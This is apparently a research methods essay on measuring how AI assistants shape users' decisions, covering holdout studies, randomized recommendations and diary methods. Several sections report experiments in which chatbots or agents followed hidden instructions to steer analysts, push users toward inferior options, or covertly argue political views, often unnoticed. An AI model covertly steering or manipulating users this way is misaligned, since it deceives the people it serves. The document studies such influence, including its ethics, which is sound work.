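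For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*0(1 − *p*0) + *p*1(1 − *p*1)] ÷ (*p*1 − *p*0)²

where *p*0 and *p*1 are the shares choosing A without and with the assistant. Here that is 7.85 × 0.4991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,400 users per group, if each user contributes one decision. The squared term at the end makes small effects expensive, since halving the effect quadruples the number of users.

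| Situation | Difference between groups | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out users have no other assistant | 3 points | 4,400 |
| 40% of held-out users turn to a rival with the same influence | 1.8 points | 12,100 |
| The assistant moves 20% of consulted decisions to A and 10% to B | 1 point | 39,200 |
| Encouragement that raises use by only 15 points | 0.45 points | 194,000 |

Correcting for use doesn't reduce these numbers, because dividing 1.8 by 0.6 gives the original 3 points but enlarges the margin of error by the same factor.

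In the third row, the assistant changes as many decisions as in the first, but the study needs nine times as many users because most of the changes cancel out. A holdout is therefore best at detecting advice that pushes nearly everyone the same way. It could miss an assistant that strongly influences individuals but gives them different advice.

The study needs more users if the decision is rare. If 12% of users get a job offer within six months, detecting a 3-point shift in how they respond would take more than 36,000 users per group for half a year. Common decisions require fewer users because each person makes several. With ten decisions per user, the 4,400 users needed per group falls to about 830 if one person's decisions are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), and to about 2,400 if they are much alike (0.5).

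Analyzing only the decisions on which people consult the assistant, or would if they had it, would reduce the required sample the most. The shift among those decisions is 30 points, so about 36 of them per group would be enough. But they are hard to identify in the holdout group, where people have no assistant to consult.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with the one-day group as the control. They had the control group abstain briefly to make the two groups' experiences more alike, so that the 14-day group would be less inclined to report the benefits they thought the researchers expected.

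The researchers measured loneliness, well-being and social contact, all self-reported. They didn't measure what participants decided about money, health or work, so the experiment can't show how many decisions ChatGPT had been changing.

Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. This group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. In daily surveys they reported interacting with more people than the control group did, and the gap widened over the two weeks. Working time, mood and broader well-being showed no clear difference. Loneliness fell further among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how many minutes a day they usually used it made no difference.

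These results are somewhat surprising, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than company. The researchers suggest that AI takes over small requests that people would otherwise make of each other. In written answers at the end, 7.7% of the 14-day group said without prompting that they had turned to people for help or interaction they would normally have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas.

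Those answers are some of the most useful evidence in the study for measuring decisions. If people without an assistant ask a friend instead, an experiment measures the assistant's influence compared with the friend's, and a friend's advice about a job offer could easily change more decisions than a chatbot's.

The same design would need many more people to detect an effect on decisions. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no decision on which people split evenly, that is a shift of 15 percentage points, five times the shift in the example above.

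Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group abstained for their whole assigned period. Dividing the 0.10 by 0.81 to roughly correct for incomplete compliance gives 0.12, which is probably too high because it treats someone who sent ChatGPT one message on the thirteenth day as if they had never given it up.

### A conversation about inflation

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, came closer to measuring everyday financial decisions. In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to four groups:

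| | No AI conversation | AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **No inflation figures** | Control group | Up to five minutes with an AI about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving |
| **Inflation figures** | Told the actual past rate | Both |

Researchers wanted to know why people who expect prices to rise often don't change what they spend. Comparing people with high and low expectations would be confounded, so they told a random group the actual inflation rate to change what those people expected. *The Causal Effects of Inflation Expectations on Households' Beliefs and Actions* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2024) explains that researchers can then use outside records or a follow-up survey to find out what people did.

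Randomizing the conversation separately from the information about inflation shows whether the AI changes how people act on what they expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who learn inflation is higher than they thought spend $30 more that month if they have no conversation, and $5 less if they have one. The AI would have changed their response by $35. People who learn inflation is lower than they thought might respond in the opposite direction, so an experiment that randomized only the conversation could show almost no effect, because the result would average the two groups.

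Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil report that this advice changed how expectations translated into planned and actual spending, but left people's uncertainty about inflation, their explanations of it and their grasp of economic concepts largely unchanged. A study that measured only understanding would therefore have missed the effect on spending.

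The control group had no conversation, so some of the effect may come from spending five minutes thinking about one's budget, which a friend or a blank worksheet might also have prompted. A group that talked to the AI about something neutral, like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, would help separate that from the effect of the AI itself. The experiment also tested a single conversation that the researchers arranged. People who choose when to ask, and ask repeatedly over several months, could respond more or less strongly.

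### Generative AI in an online shop

Purchases are decisions that shops record automatically. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed seven randomized experiments that a large international online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Each experiment added generative AI to one part of the business and compared the results with those of the retailer's usual practice. In the four below, the retailer randomized customers and the researchers had detailed purchase records.

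| What the AI did | Customers | Length of data | Change in share who bought | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | 44,614 | Two months | +1.3 points | +16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | 1.8 million | Nine days per language | +0.10 points | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | 4.8 million | One week per language | +0.06 points | +2.1% |
| Wrote marketing notifications | 13.7 million | One day | +0.005 points | +1.6%, could be chance |

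In a fifth experiment, the retailer randomized 1.2 million products instead of customers. AI-written titles for Google adverts had no clear effect on sales. The retailer's own analysts evaluated the other two experiments, on disputed payments and live translation, and didn't measure purchases.

The chatbot is the closest of these to a consumer assistant. It raised the share of customers who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.3%, or 13 more buyers per 1,000 customers. Average spending per buyer didn't clearly change, so the extra sales came from people who would otherwise have bought nothing on the site during the experiment. Without the chatbot, some of them might have bought the same thing from another shop, or from this one a month later, and the retailer's sales figures for those two months would not show it.

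This experiment needed far fewer people than the others partly because the retailer included only customers who had asked for help, so the many shoppers who never ask didn't dilute the effect. A company with a help button could likewise include only the users who click it, and would avoid needing most of the extra participants in the power calculation.

But the control group received an automatic message that no customer service was available. Some of those customers may have left in annoyance, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it was. To address this, Fang and colleagues also compared other arrangements. The chatbot alone performed about as well as human staff. When human staff could take over from the chatbot if necessary, the measured effect depended on the comparison. Customers spent 25% more than those who got the automatic message, but only 11.5% more than those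 served by humans alone, and the evidence for the 11.5% is weaker.

The marketing notifications are a real example of correcting for use. Only about 40% of the customers assigned to AI-written messages received them, and the rest got messages written by staff. Assignment to AI-written messages raised sales by an estimated $0.0004 per customer. Dividing by 0.4 gives $0.001 per customer who received an AI-written message, which raises the estimated increase in sales from 1.6% to 4%. The standard error also grows, from $0.0008 to $0.002, so the larger estimate is no easier to distinguish from zero. Fang and colleagues assume that the retailer chose the 40% at random. Extending the estimate to everyone else requires this assumption, but estimating the average effect in dollars on customers who received the messages does not.

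More sales aren't necessarily good for customers, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive writing. The return rates are mildly reassuring: they fell by 3.9% for AI-written descriptions and 11.4% for AI-written notifications, and did not clearly change for the chatbot or the search feature. However, only buyers can return things, and the AI changed who bought, so these comparisons are not between randomly assigned groups.

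### Rival assistants and second-hand advice

When held-out users switch to a rival, the difference between the groups shrinks. Whether this is an error depends on what the study is meant to measure. A company that wants to know what its own product adds when rivals are available should report the 1.8 points from the power calculation. A government that wants to know how much AI changes decisions needs the 3 points, so it must either block the rivals or measure how many people used them.

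The correction for use recovers the 3 points only if the rival has the same influence. If the 40% who switch use an assistant that favours B as strongly as the original favours A, the held-out group would move 1.2 points towards B on average, and the gap between the groups would grow to 4.2 points. Treating that gap as the effect compared with no assistant would overstate the effect by 40%. Surveys of held-out users should therefore ask which assistants they used and, if possible, what those assistants recommended.

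Blocking rival assistants is difficult. Zhao and colleagues' browser extension blocked 36 AI sites in Chrome. It also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages from any device, but it couldn't do this for other assistants, so the researchers had to rely on participants to admit using those on their phones. AI-written summaries in search results are even harder to remove.

Held-out users can also get an assistant's advice second-hand. If a husband loses access and his wife keeps hers, they may still choose their mortgage with its help. This makes the groups more alike, so the effect looks smaller. Competition can make the effect look larger. If an assistant sends half of a town's jobseekers to the same vacancies, the other half may find those jobs taken, and their losses would add to the assistant's measured benefit.

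Fang and colleagues expected neither problem to be large. They estimated that buyers in the AI groups made up less than 3% of the retailer's active shoppers, and most of the features worked in the background, where customers wouldn't notice them or mention them to friends. Neither reason would apply to a popular chatbot that people consult about their marriages. Researchers could instead randomize whole households or workplaces, but they would need more users. With workplaces of 50 people whose decisions are only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.02), the study would need about twice as many.

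### People who drop out

Randomization makes the groups comparable at the start, but people can leave a study for reasons connected to their group. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The bonus for complying may explain this, because the 14-day group earned $80 and the one-day group $5.71. More people can also drop out of the more demanding condition. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a seven-day trial, 23% of those assigned to chat with an AI every day dropped out, compared with 14% of those who only answered questions.

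Gaps of this size could hide a realistic effect on decisions. Suppose a study had Zhao and colleagues' completion rates, and half of those who answered in each group chose option A. If all the missing people in the 14-day group had chosen A and all those in the one-day group had chosen B, the true shares choosing A would be 57% and 37%. If the missing people's choices were reversed, the difference would be 20 points in the other direction.

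Those are extreme cases, and the range narrows if we assume that everyone who stayed in the one-day group would also have stayed in the 14-day group. Then about 14% of the 14-day group's answers come from people who would have left the one-day group. Removing that share, either all from people who chose A or all from people who chose B, gives a range of about 8 points either way, which is still much wider than a 3-point effect.

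Zhao and colleagues adjusted statistically for the missing answers, and two methods gave similar results for loneliness. Such adjustments work only if the people who left resemble those who stayed, after accounting for the recorded differences between them. Company records avoid much of the problem, since a bank can see a customer's savings whether or not they answer surveys. But the bank can no longer see the savings of customers who leave it because they miss the assistant.

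### Running a holdout for months

None of these experiments withheld an assistant for long enough to show how its influence develops over months. Zhao and colleagues had participants give up AI for two weeks and surveyed them again two weeks after that. The retailer's experiments lasted two months at most. Alibaba's test ran for four weeks, and the company gave the assistant to every agent the day after the test ended, so no group without it remained for a longer comparison.

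Companies have a reason to end the study early, since a feature that works is worth more when everyone has it. There is also an ethical reason, because keeping an assistant from people for six months may do real harm if it helps them notice a dangerous symptom or avoid an expensive loan. Before the study, though, nobody knows whether the assistant's influence is good overall, and Zhao and colleagues' participants became slightly less lonely without their assistant.

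Researchers need 4,400 users per group only if the groups are equal in size. If the main group has 99 users for every one in the holdout, they can detect the same 3-point shift by withholding the assistant from about 2,200 people. They can also withhold just one feature, such as investment recommendations, and leave the rest of the assistant running, including any urgent warnings.

Asking users for consent makes it harder to get an accurate result. Zhao and colleagues had approval from Stanford's ethics board, and their participants knew they would be giving up the assistant. But of the 7,900 people they screened, only 2,895 were willing to give it up for $40 a week. A company that assigns its holdout without asking gets a more representative group, but those users haven't agreed to lose the assistant. Asking a large random sample for consent and then randomizing those who agree is fairer,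 but the result applies only to people who would agree.

Some companies may prefer to rotate the holdout, withholding the assistant from a different group of users each month. This spreads the burden and keeps a comparison running all year, but the comparison group will always have lost the assistant only a few weeks earlier. A company that wants to estimate how six months of advice affects users' savings has to withhold the assistant from the same people for all six months.

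## Randomizing what the assistant recommends

Researchers can randomize what an assistant recommends without taking it away from anyone. Suppose users ask whether to pay off a loan early or build up their savings, and either would be sensible. The assistant leans towards paying off the loan for a random half of them and towards saving for the other half. If the two halves then act differently by more than chance can explain, the assistant's leaning caused the difference.

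Both groups spend time thinking about their money, see similar calculations and are reminded that they have a loan. These general effects of having help cancel out when the groups are compared, which leaves only the effect of the recommendation. For the same reason, the design can't show whether users are better off with the assistant than without it.

Randomizing recommendations also doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), note that researchers studying overreliance usually look at cases where people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, so they have to know which advice was wrong. Most questions about jobs, savings or relationships have no correct answer.

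### The flip rate

The result of this design is the *flip rate*:

flip rate = share choosing A when the assistant leans to A − share choosing A when it leans to B

If 65% of users pay off the loan when the assistant favours paying it off, and 35% do when it favours saving, the flip rate is 30 percentage points.

Some papers instead report how often users agreed with the assistant. When half of the leans go each way, one figure gives the other. Agreement is the average of the share choosing A under a lean to A and the share choosing B under a lean to B, which works out as ½ + ½ × flip rate. Rearranging gives

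flip rate = 2 × agreement − 1

so 86% agreement is a flip rate of 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 points. With no influence at all, agreement would be 50% and the flip rate zero. The shortcut fails when the leans are unequal. If an assistant favours A for 80% of users, and 80% of users choose A whatever it recommends, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even though the lean has no effect.

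A flip rate of 72 points means that at least 72% of the choices would have been reversed if the assistant had leaned the other way. If nobody deliberately goes against the assistant, the share is exactly 72%. The other 28% of choices would have been the same under either lean, and half of those match the lean by chance, which brings agreement to 86%. If some people do go against the assistant, the share of choices that would have been reversed is higher than 72%.

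When the assistant's lean is random, it matches the option the user would have chosen anyway about half the time. So with a flip rate of 72 points, only about 36% of choices would differ from those people would make without an assistant, provided the assistant doesn't affect the other 28%.

Comparing two opposite leans also takes fewer people. Suppose users would split evenly between two options without advice, and a lean moves 15 in every 100 of them towards the option it favours. A lean towards one option would then raise its share from 50% to 65%, and detecting that difference takes about 167 users per group by the formula used for holdouts. A lean the other way would lower the share to 35%. The difference between the two leans is therefore twice as large, and detecting it takes about 40 users per group.

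### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

In October 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a trial of this kind in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*. The question behind it was whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In sessions of about an hour, Herdağdelen and colleagues had 50 professional analysts, all experienced in estimating cause and effect from data, do an analysis with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs.

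The client was a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidized advisory service for its members. Its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, and otherwise to close it. The board hadn't defined productivity, and the analysts had to settle that and three other questions before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

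| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels, with statistical adjustment | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

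For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent which option to argue for and to argue honestly. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the instruction forbade falsifying data and required the agent to drop its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. No participant suspected that the agent had been assigned a side.

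The researchers registered four quantities to estimate:

| Outcome | Effect of the lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option in the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

The 72 points correspond to 86% agreement on the four analytical decisions. KIberblick reports that in 77% of these decisions, the agent argued for its side before the participant had taken a position. The researchers think many participants had no opinion at that stage. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Since Claude Code was also doing the programming, accepting its choice took less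 effort than redirecting the agent, so some of the 72 points may reflect convenience rather than persuasion, a question the researchers leave open.

The effect on switching is harder to explain by a lack of opinions, because these participants had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched. The effect was 53 points, so only about 7% switched when the agent agreed, which is a rough estimate of how many would have changed their minds anyway.

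The lean had less effect on the final recommendation, an estimated 17 points. If the lean did nothing, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a plausible range of about zero to 35 points, too wide to say whether the agent's lean mattered at this stage.

Even if it didn't, the agent could still have influenced the recommendation through the four earlier decisions, which affected the estimate that participants could compare with the board's threshold. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that each decision could shift the estimate by several percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the four randomly assigned leans correctly predicted 82% of recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation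 would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was not among the four registered tests, and with so few people some of the improvement could be luck, but the explanation is plausible. Similarly, an assistant that never recommends a particular house may still influence which one a buyer chooses by suggesting how much weight to give the commute.

### What the analysts noticed

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

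This doesn't prove that the other 85% were unaware of its influence. People normally justify a decision by giving their reasons, not where they heard them, and an analyst may repeat an argument after checking that it is sound. But Turner is right that asking people how much they relied on an AI doesn't fully measure its influence. Participants who had followed every lean were also as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

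Experience did not clearly protect participants. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference. But the trial had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate gap between novices and veterans. Almost a third of participants had at most two years' professional experience in analysis.

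This design does not measure the general benefit of AI help, but IT之家 reports figures on it. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. However, 新智元 reports that the comparison group was just 11 people who had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their work. If the benefit is real, an analyst could do better work with the agent while leaving most of the judgment calls to it.

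The trial was also limited to one session and one task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not farming. They had no personal stake in how a fictional cooperative weighted its farms, and might resist the assistant's recommendation more if they were choosing their own pension. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so it protects less well against choosing analyses to suit the data. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason not to read much into the effect of 17 points.

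The researchers had also told the agent to take sides. An ordinary agent may argue less insistently, but it isn't neutral. KIberblick reports that when the researchers didn't tell the agent to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In normal use, nearly everyone who gave it this task would get the same recommendations. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus. A high flip rate also implies that a new version of the model that recommends different options could change many users' choices at once.

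### When one option is worse

A flip rate between two defensible options measures how much the assistant's lean moves people, but not whether the lean harms them or counts as steering. To study harm, researchers can make one option better by design. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes such an experiment, which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues ran with 233 participants. Each scenario, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, had one best option and three inferior ones. Participants rated their preferences before and after talking to a neutral adviser, one with a hidden objective of promoting an inferior option, or one with the same hidden objective and a set of influence tactics.

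The hidden objective shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Users' satisfaction would therefore be a poor warning sign. However, participants were stating preferences in hypothetical situations, not buying products or handling real arguments with friends.

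### Eight weeks of covert argument

Both of these experiments made sure that people talked to the AI about the choice under study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users decide what to talk about. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. They then randomized 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

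- 1,422 got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

The covert chatbot argued against each participant's existing view. It could bring up basic income only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Participants in every group earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

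This differs slightly from the analyst trial. The direction of the argument was random only for the 99 people in the covert group who began with a neutral view. For everyone else, it depended on their prior opinion. The main comparison was between an assistant that leaned toward one side and one that didn't.

The outcome was participants' attitude toward guaranteed incomes, measured by three questions on five-point scales. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the average by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or 0.05 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The one overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

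Velez and colleagues also treated one question as a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. Covert argument shifted support by 1 point, which could easily be chance, while the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect at any point and no clear sign that the effect was growing.

### Exposure and effect per exposed user

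The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter a mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. The share rose to 60%. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

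A total effect like this one has two parts:

total effect = share of users exposed × effect per exposed user

If the instruction had no effect on people who never encountered the topic, the effect per exposed user is 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06. This is the same correction as the one for use, with exposure to a message in place of use of a product. Some mentions of basic income didn't argue the assigned side, so Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation that counts users as exposed only if they encountered at least one argument for that side. Being in the covert group raised the share of such users by 51 percentage points, and the resulting estimate of the effect is 0.068.

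So limited exposure explains only part of the gap. If everyone had encountered the topic and responded like the 60% who did, the total effect would have risen from 0.034 to about 0.06, still a sixth of 0.36.

In an earlier side experiment on the same platform, while participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly gave it one of two hidden instructions: to argue that social media is good for mental health, or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss the topic with it. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations towards the favourable view, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers had removed the instructions, it was 0.03 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They did not preregister this experiment.

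| Comparison | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Covert argument about basic income, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| The same, per user who met any mention | about 0.06 |
| The same, per user who met the assigned argument | 0.068 |
| Covert argument about social media, with participants paid to discuss it | 0.168 |
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

Hidden instructions can therefore change attitudes by more than 0.068 when users are discussing the topic. The topics and comparisons also differ, so the whole gap between 0.068 and 0.168 shouldn't be attributed to whether users were discussing the topic. But the chatbot's models could clearly persuade people about basic income too. In a separate test before launch, single conversations with the two models moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

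Part of the reason the effect per exposed user was small is probably that the covert arguments were so brief. The sentences naming basic income had a median total of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Participants who saw the assigned argument saw it in about 2.7 conversations on average, so a typical total was perhaps 150 words over eight weeks. That isn't far below 212, yet the effect was about a fifth as large. A remark at the end of an answer about tax forms probably also gets less attention than an argument about the topic the user is discussing.

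Timing probably also matters. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, whereas some participants had last encountered a covert argument weeks before they were surveyed. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect per exposed user was 0.14. Velez and colleagues caution against interpreting this estimate causally, since participants' own behaviour determined who was in the subgroup, but it is consistent with the fading of the social-media effect.

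They also found no sign that people with more exposure were persuaded more, but the experiment couldn't have distinguished an effect proportional to the number of conversations from no effect. Using conversations from before the experiment, they predicted who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. If the effect were proportional, one standard deviation more predicted exposure would have added only about 0.014, and the confidence interval, −0.045 to 0.038, includes both that value and zero.

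### Why the analysts moved so much further

A flip rate compares two opposite leans, whereas the basic-income experiment compared a lean with no lean. If the two leans in the analyst trial had equally strong effects, the nearest equivalent there is half of 72, or about 36 points. On the imaginary ballot, the comparable figures are 1 point for eight weeks of covert argument and 21 for the overt conversation. The effect of the overt conversation is closer to the effect in the analyst trial than to the effect of covert argument.

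The most important difference is that the analysts' task forced them to make every decision on which the agent leaned one way. They couldn't estimate a rise in productivity without deciding how to measure it, whereas a person planning a holiday never has to take a position on basic income. In Velez and colleagues' data, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

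The outcomes differ too. Many analysts had probably never thought about how to weight these farms, and agreeing with the agent gave them an answer they needed. The voters had already reported their views on basic income several times, and the chatbot argued against those views without being asked. But prior opinions can't be the whole explanation, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched more than half the time when the agent disagreed.

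Everyday decisions probably fall between the two. People who ask a chatbot whether to accept a job offer have raised the subject themselves. They need an answer, as the analysts did, but they also have to live with the result. Neither trial measured a decision with lasting consequences for the person making it.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies, because these experiments guarantee a conversation that rarely happens in ordinary life. Their evidence is good for political topics that users seldom raise. They cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% of those conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

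The researchers made persuasion easier than usual by choosing an issue on which few people have firm views, paying participants to keep chatting and adding prompts about economics. But persuasion was also harder in some ways, because they deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and did not change its training, and because participants knew they were in a study. They also note that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

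The conclusion doesn't extend to decisions on which people ask for advice. Someone who asks which of two loans to take has raised the subject themselves and wants a recommendation. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, several times the share for any of the political topics. For these questions, an experiment that guarantees a conversation about the decision may give a fairly realistic estimate, at least of what happens when people ask.

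The researchers also argue that stronger persuasion could drive users away. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to say that it felt biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13). They also said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not clearly send fewer messages, but the payments may have kept them active. Bias may also be harder to notice when the user wants a recommendation. In the analyst trial, the agent argued openly for its side, and nobody suspected that the researchers had chosen that side.

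### Keeping a lean for months

To measure how influence develops over months, researchers would have to make the assistant lean the same way every time it advises a given user. The analyst trial randomized the lean separately for each decision. That works well for measuring a recommendation's immediate effect, but over months the effects of opposing leans would partly cancel out. Researchers could instead have the assistant always favour saving for one random group and always favour spending for another. They could then see whether the hundredth suggestion still has an effect, and whether users in the first group start to save without asking the assistant.

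Such a trial could be much smaller than a holdout. Suppose 12% of users face a particular choice within six months, a tenth of them ask the assistant about it, and the flip rate among those who ask is 30 points. Detecting that would take about 80 people who ask, or about 6,700 users in all. A holdout testing one of those leans against no assistant would need about 290,000 users, because it would have to include everyone who faced the choice.

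The saving depends on analysing only people who ask, which is safe only if the assistant's lean doesn't affect who asks. Researchers should therefore include users from the first time they raise the topic, before they have heard the assistant's recommendation. Even then, an assistant with a constant lean on related subjects could change who raises the topic. This doesn't seem to have happened in the basic-income experiment, where participants had about 18 conversations each that offered an opening, whether or not their assistant had the covert instruction.

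Researchers also have to check that the assistant leans as instructed. Velez and colleagues' first draft of the instruction led the chatbot to raise basic income four times as often when arguing for it as when arguing against it. They revised the wording until the two rates were closer in tests. Yet in the first week of the experiment, 29% of people whose chatbot was supposed to argue for basic income had encountered the topic, compared with 16% of those whose chatbot was supposed to argue against it. An imbalance like this makes one lean weaker than the other and reduces the flip rate, even if users would respond equally to both.

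### Consent and debriefing

These designs hide from participants that the assistant's recommendation was chosen at random. If they knew, most would presumably give it less weight, and the study would no longer measure the influence of ordinary advice. Velez and colleagues compromised by telling participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive information. They acknowledge that this may have made the chatbot less persuasive. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia reviewed the study and deemed it exempt.

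One argument for randomizing recommendations without telling users is that assistants already favor some options without disclosing it. An agent that makes the same five choices in 91% of runs influences people whether or not anyone studies it, and randomizing between two reasonable options doesn't obviously treat them worse. This argument is persuasive for choices like how to weight farms, but less persuasive for personal decisions, where a generally defensible option may be bad for a particular user.

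Researchers can reduce that risk by limiting when the lean applies. The analysts' agent had to give up its side if the data clearly contradicted it, and the social-media chatbot had to stop arguing if a user showed signs of distress. A trial of personal decisions would need similar rules, and should leave out choices that are hard to reverse, such as surgery. Researchers could also tell users beforehand that the assistant's suggestions vary at random among reasonable options. That would be more honest, but the trial would then measure how people respond to advice they know is partly arbitrary.

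Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers hid from them. A useful debriefing would name the option the assistant favoured, give the best case for the other one and let people withdraw their data. Ending the persuasion is not enough, since attitudes to social media still differed three weeks after the researchers removed the instructions.

In a trial lasting months, debriefing users after each decision would alert them to the lean and spoil later measurements, but waiting six months would leave some of them unable to change what they had decided. For purchases and loans with a cooling-off period, researchers could record the choice, debrief the user before the period ends and then end that user's part in the trial. This protects the user but prevents researchers from seeing how the influence would have developed.

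## Diaries and donated chat histories

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers picked the decision, such as whether to sign a petition or how to weight a group of farms. These experiments can't show which decisions people bring to an assistant when nobody has set them a task, who else they ask, or what they do in the following weeks. To find out, researchers can ask people to keep diaries or donate their chat histories.

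One-off surveys give only a rough idea of how people use AI advice. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people reported how often they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas. About 45% said at least a few times a week, and 12% said never. These answers depend on memory and don't show what the decisions were or whether the advice affected them.

### Three ways to keep a diary

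In an event-triggered diary, people write an entry whenever a particular thing happens. Participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) wrote one each time they used an AI model over four days. They noted which model they had chosen and why, what they typed, how satisfied they were and how they felt. This records details before people forget them. But in a diary meant to measure influence, participants should write an entry when they face a decision rather than when they open a chatbot. Otherwise the diary will leave out every decision they made without a chatbot.

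In experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, a phone app asks a few questions at random times. According to *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)*, asking about the present or the recent past reduces memory errors. *Generativity across adulthood*, a study of daily life in and around Vienna, used a typical schedule of six random signals a day for a week. The 115 people in the analysis made 2,906 entries, about 60% of the 4,830 possible. Few signals would arrive while someone was making a major decision, so the app should ask about any decisions made since the last signal.

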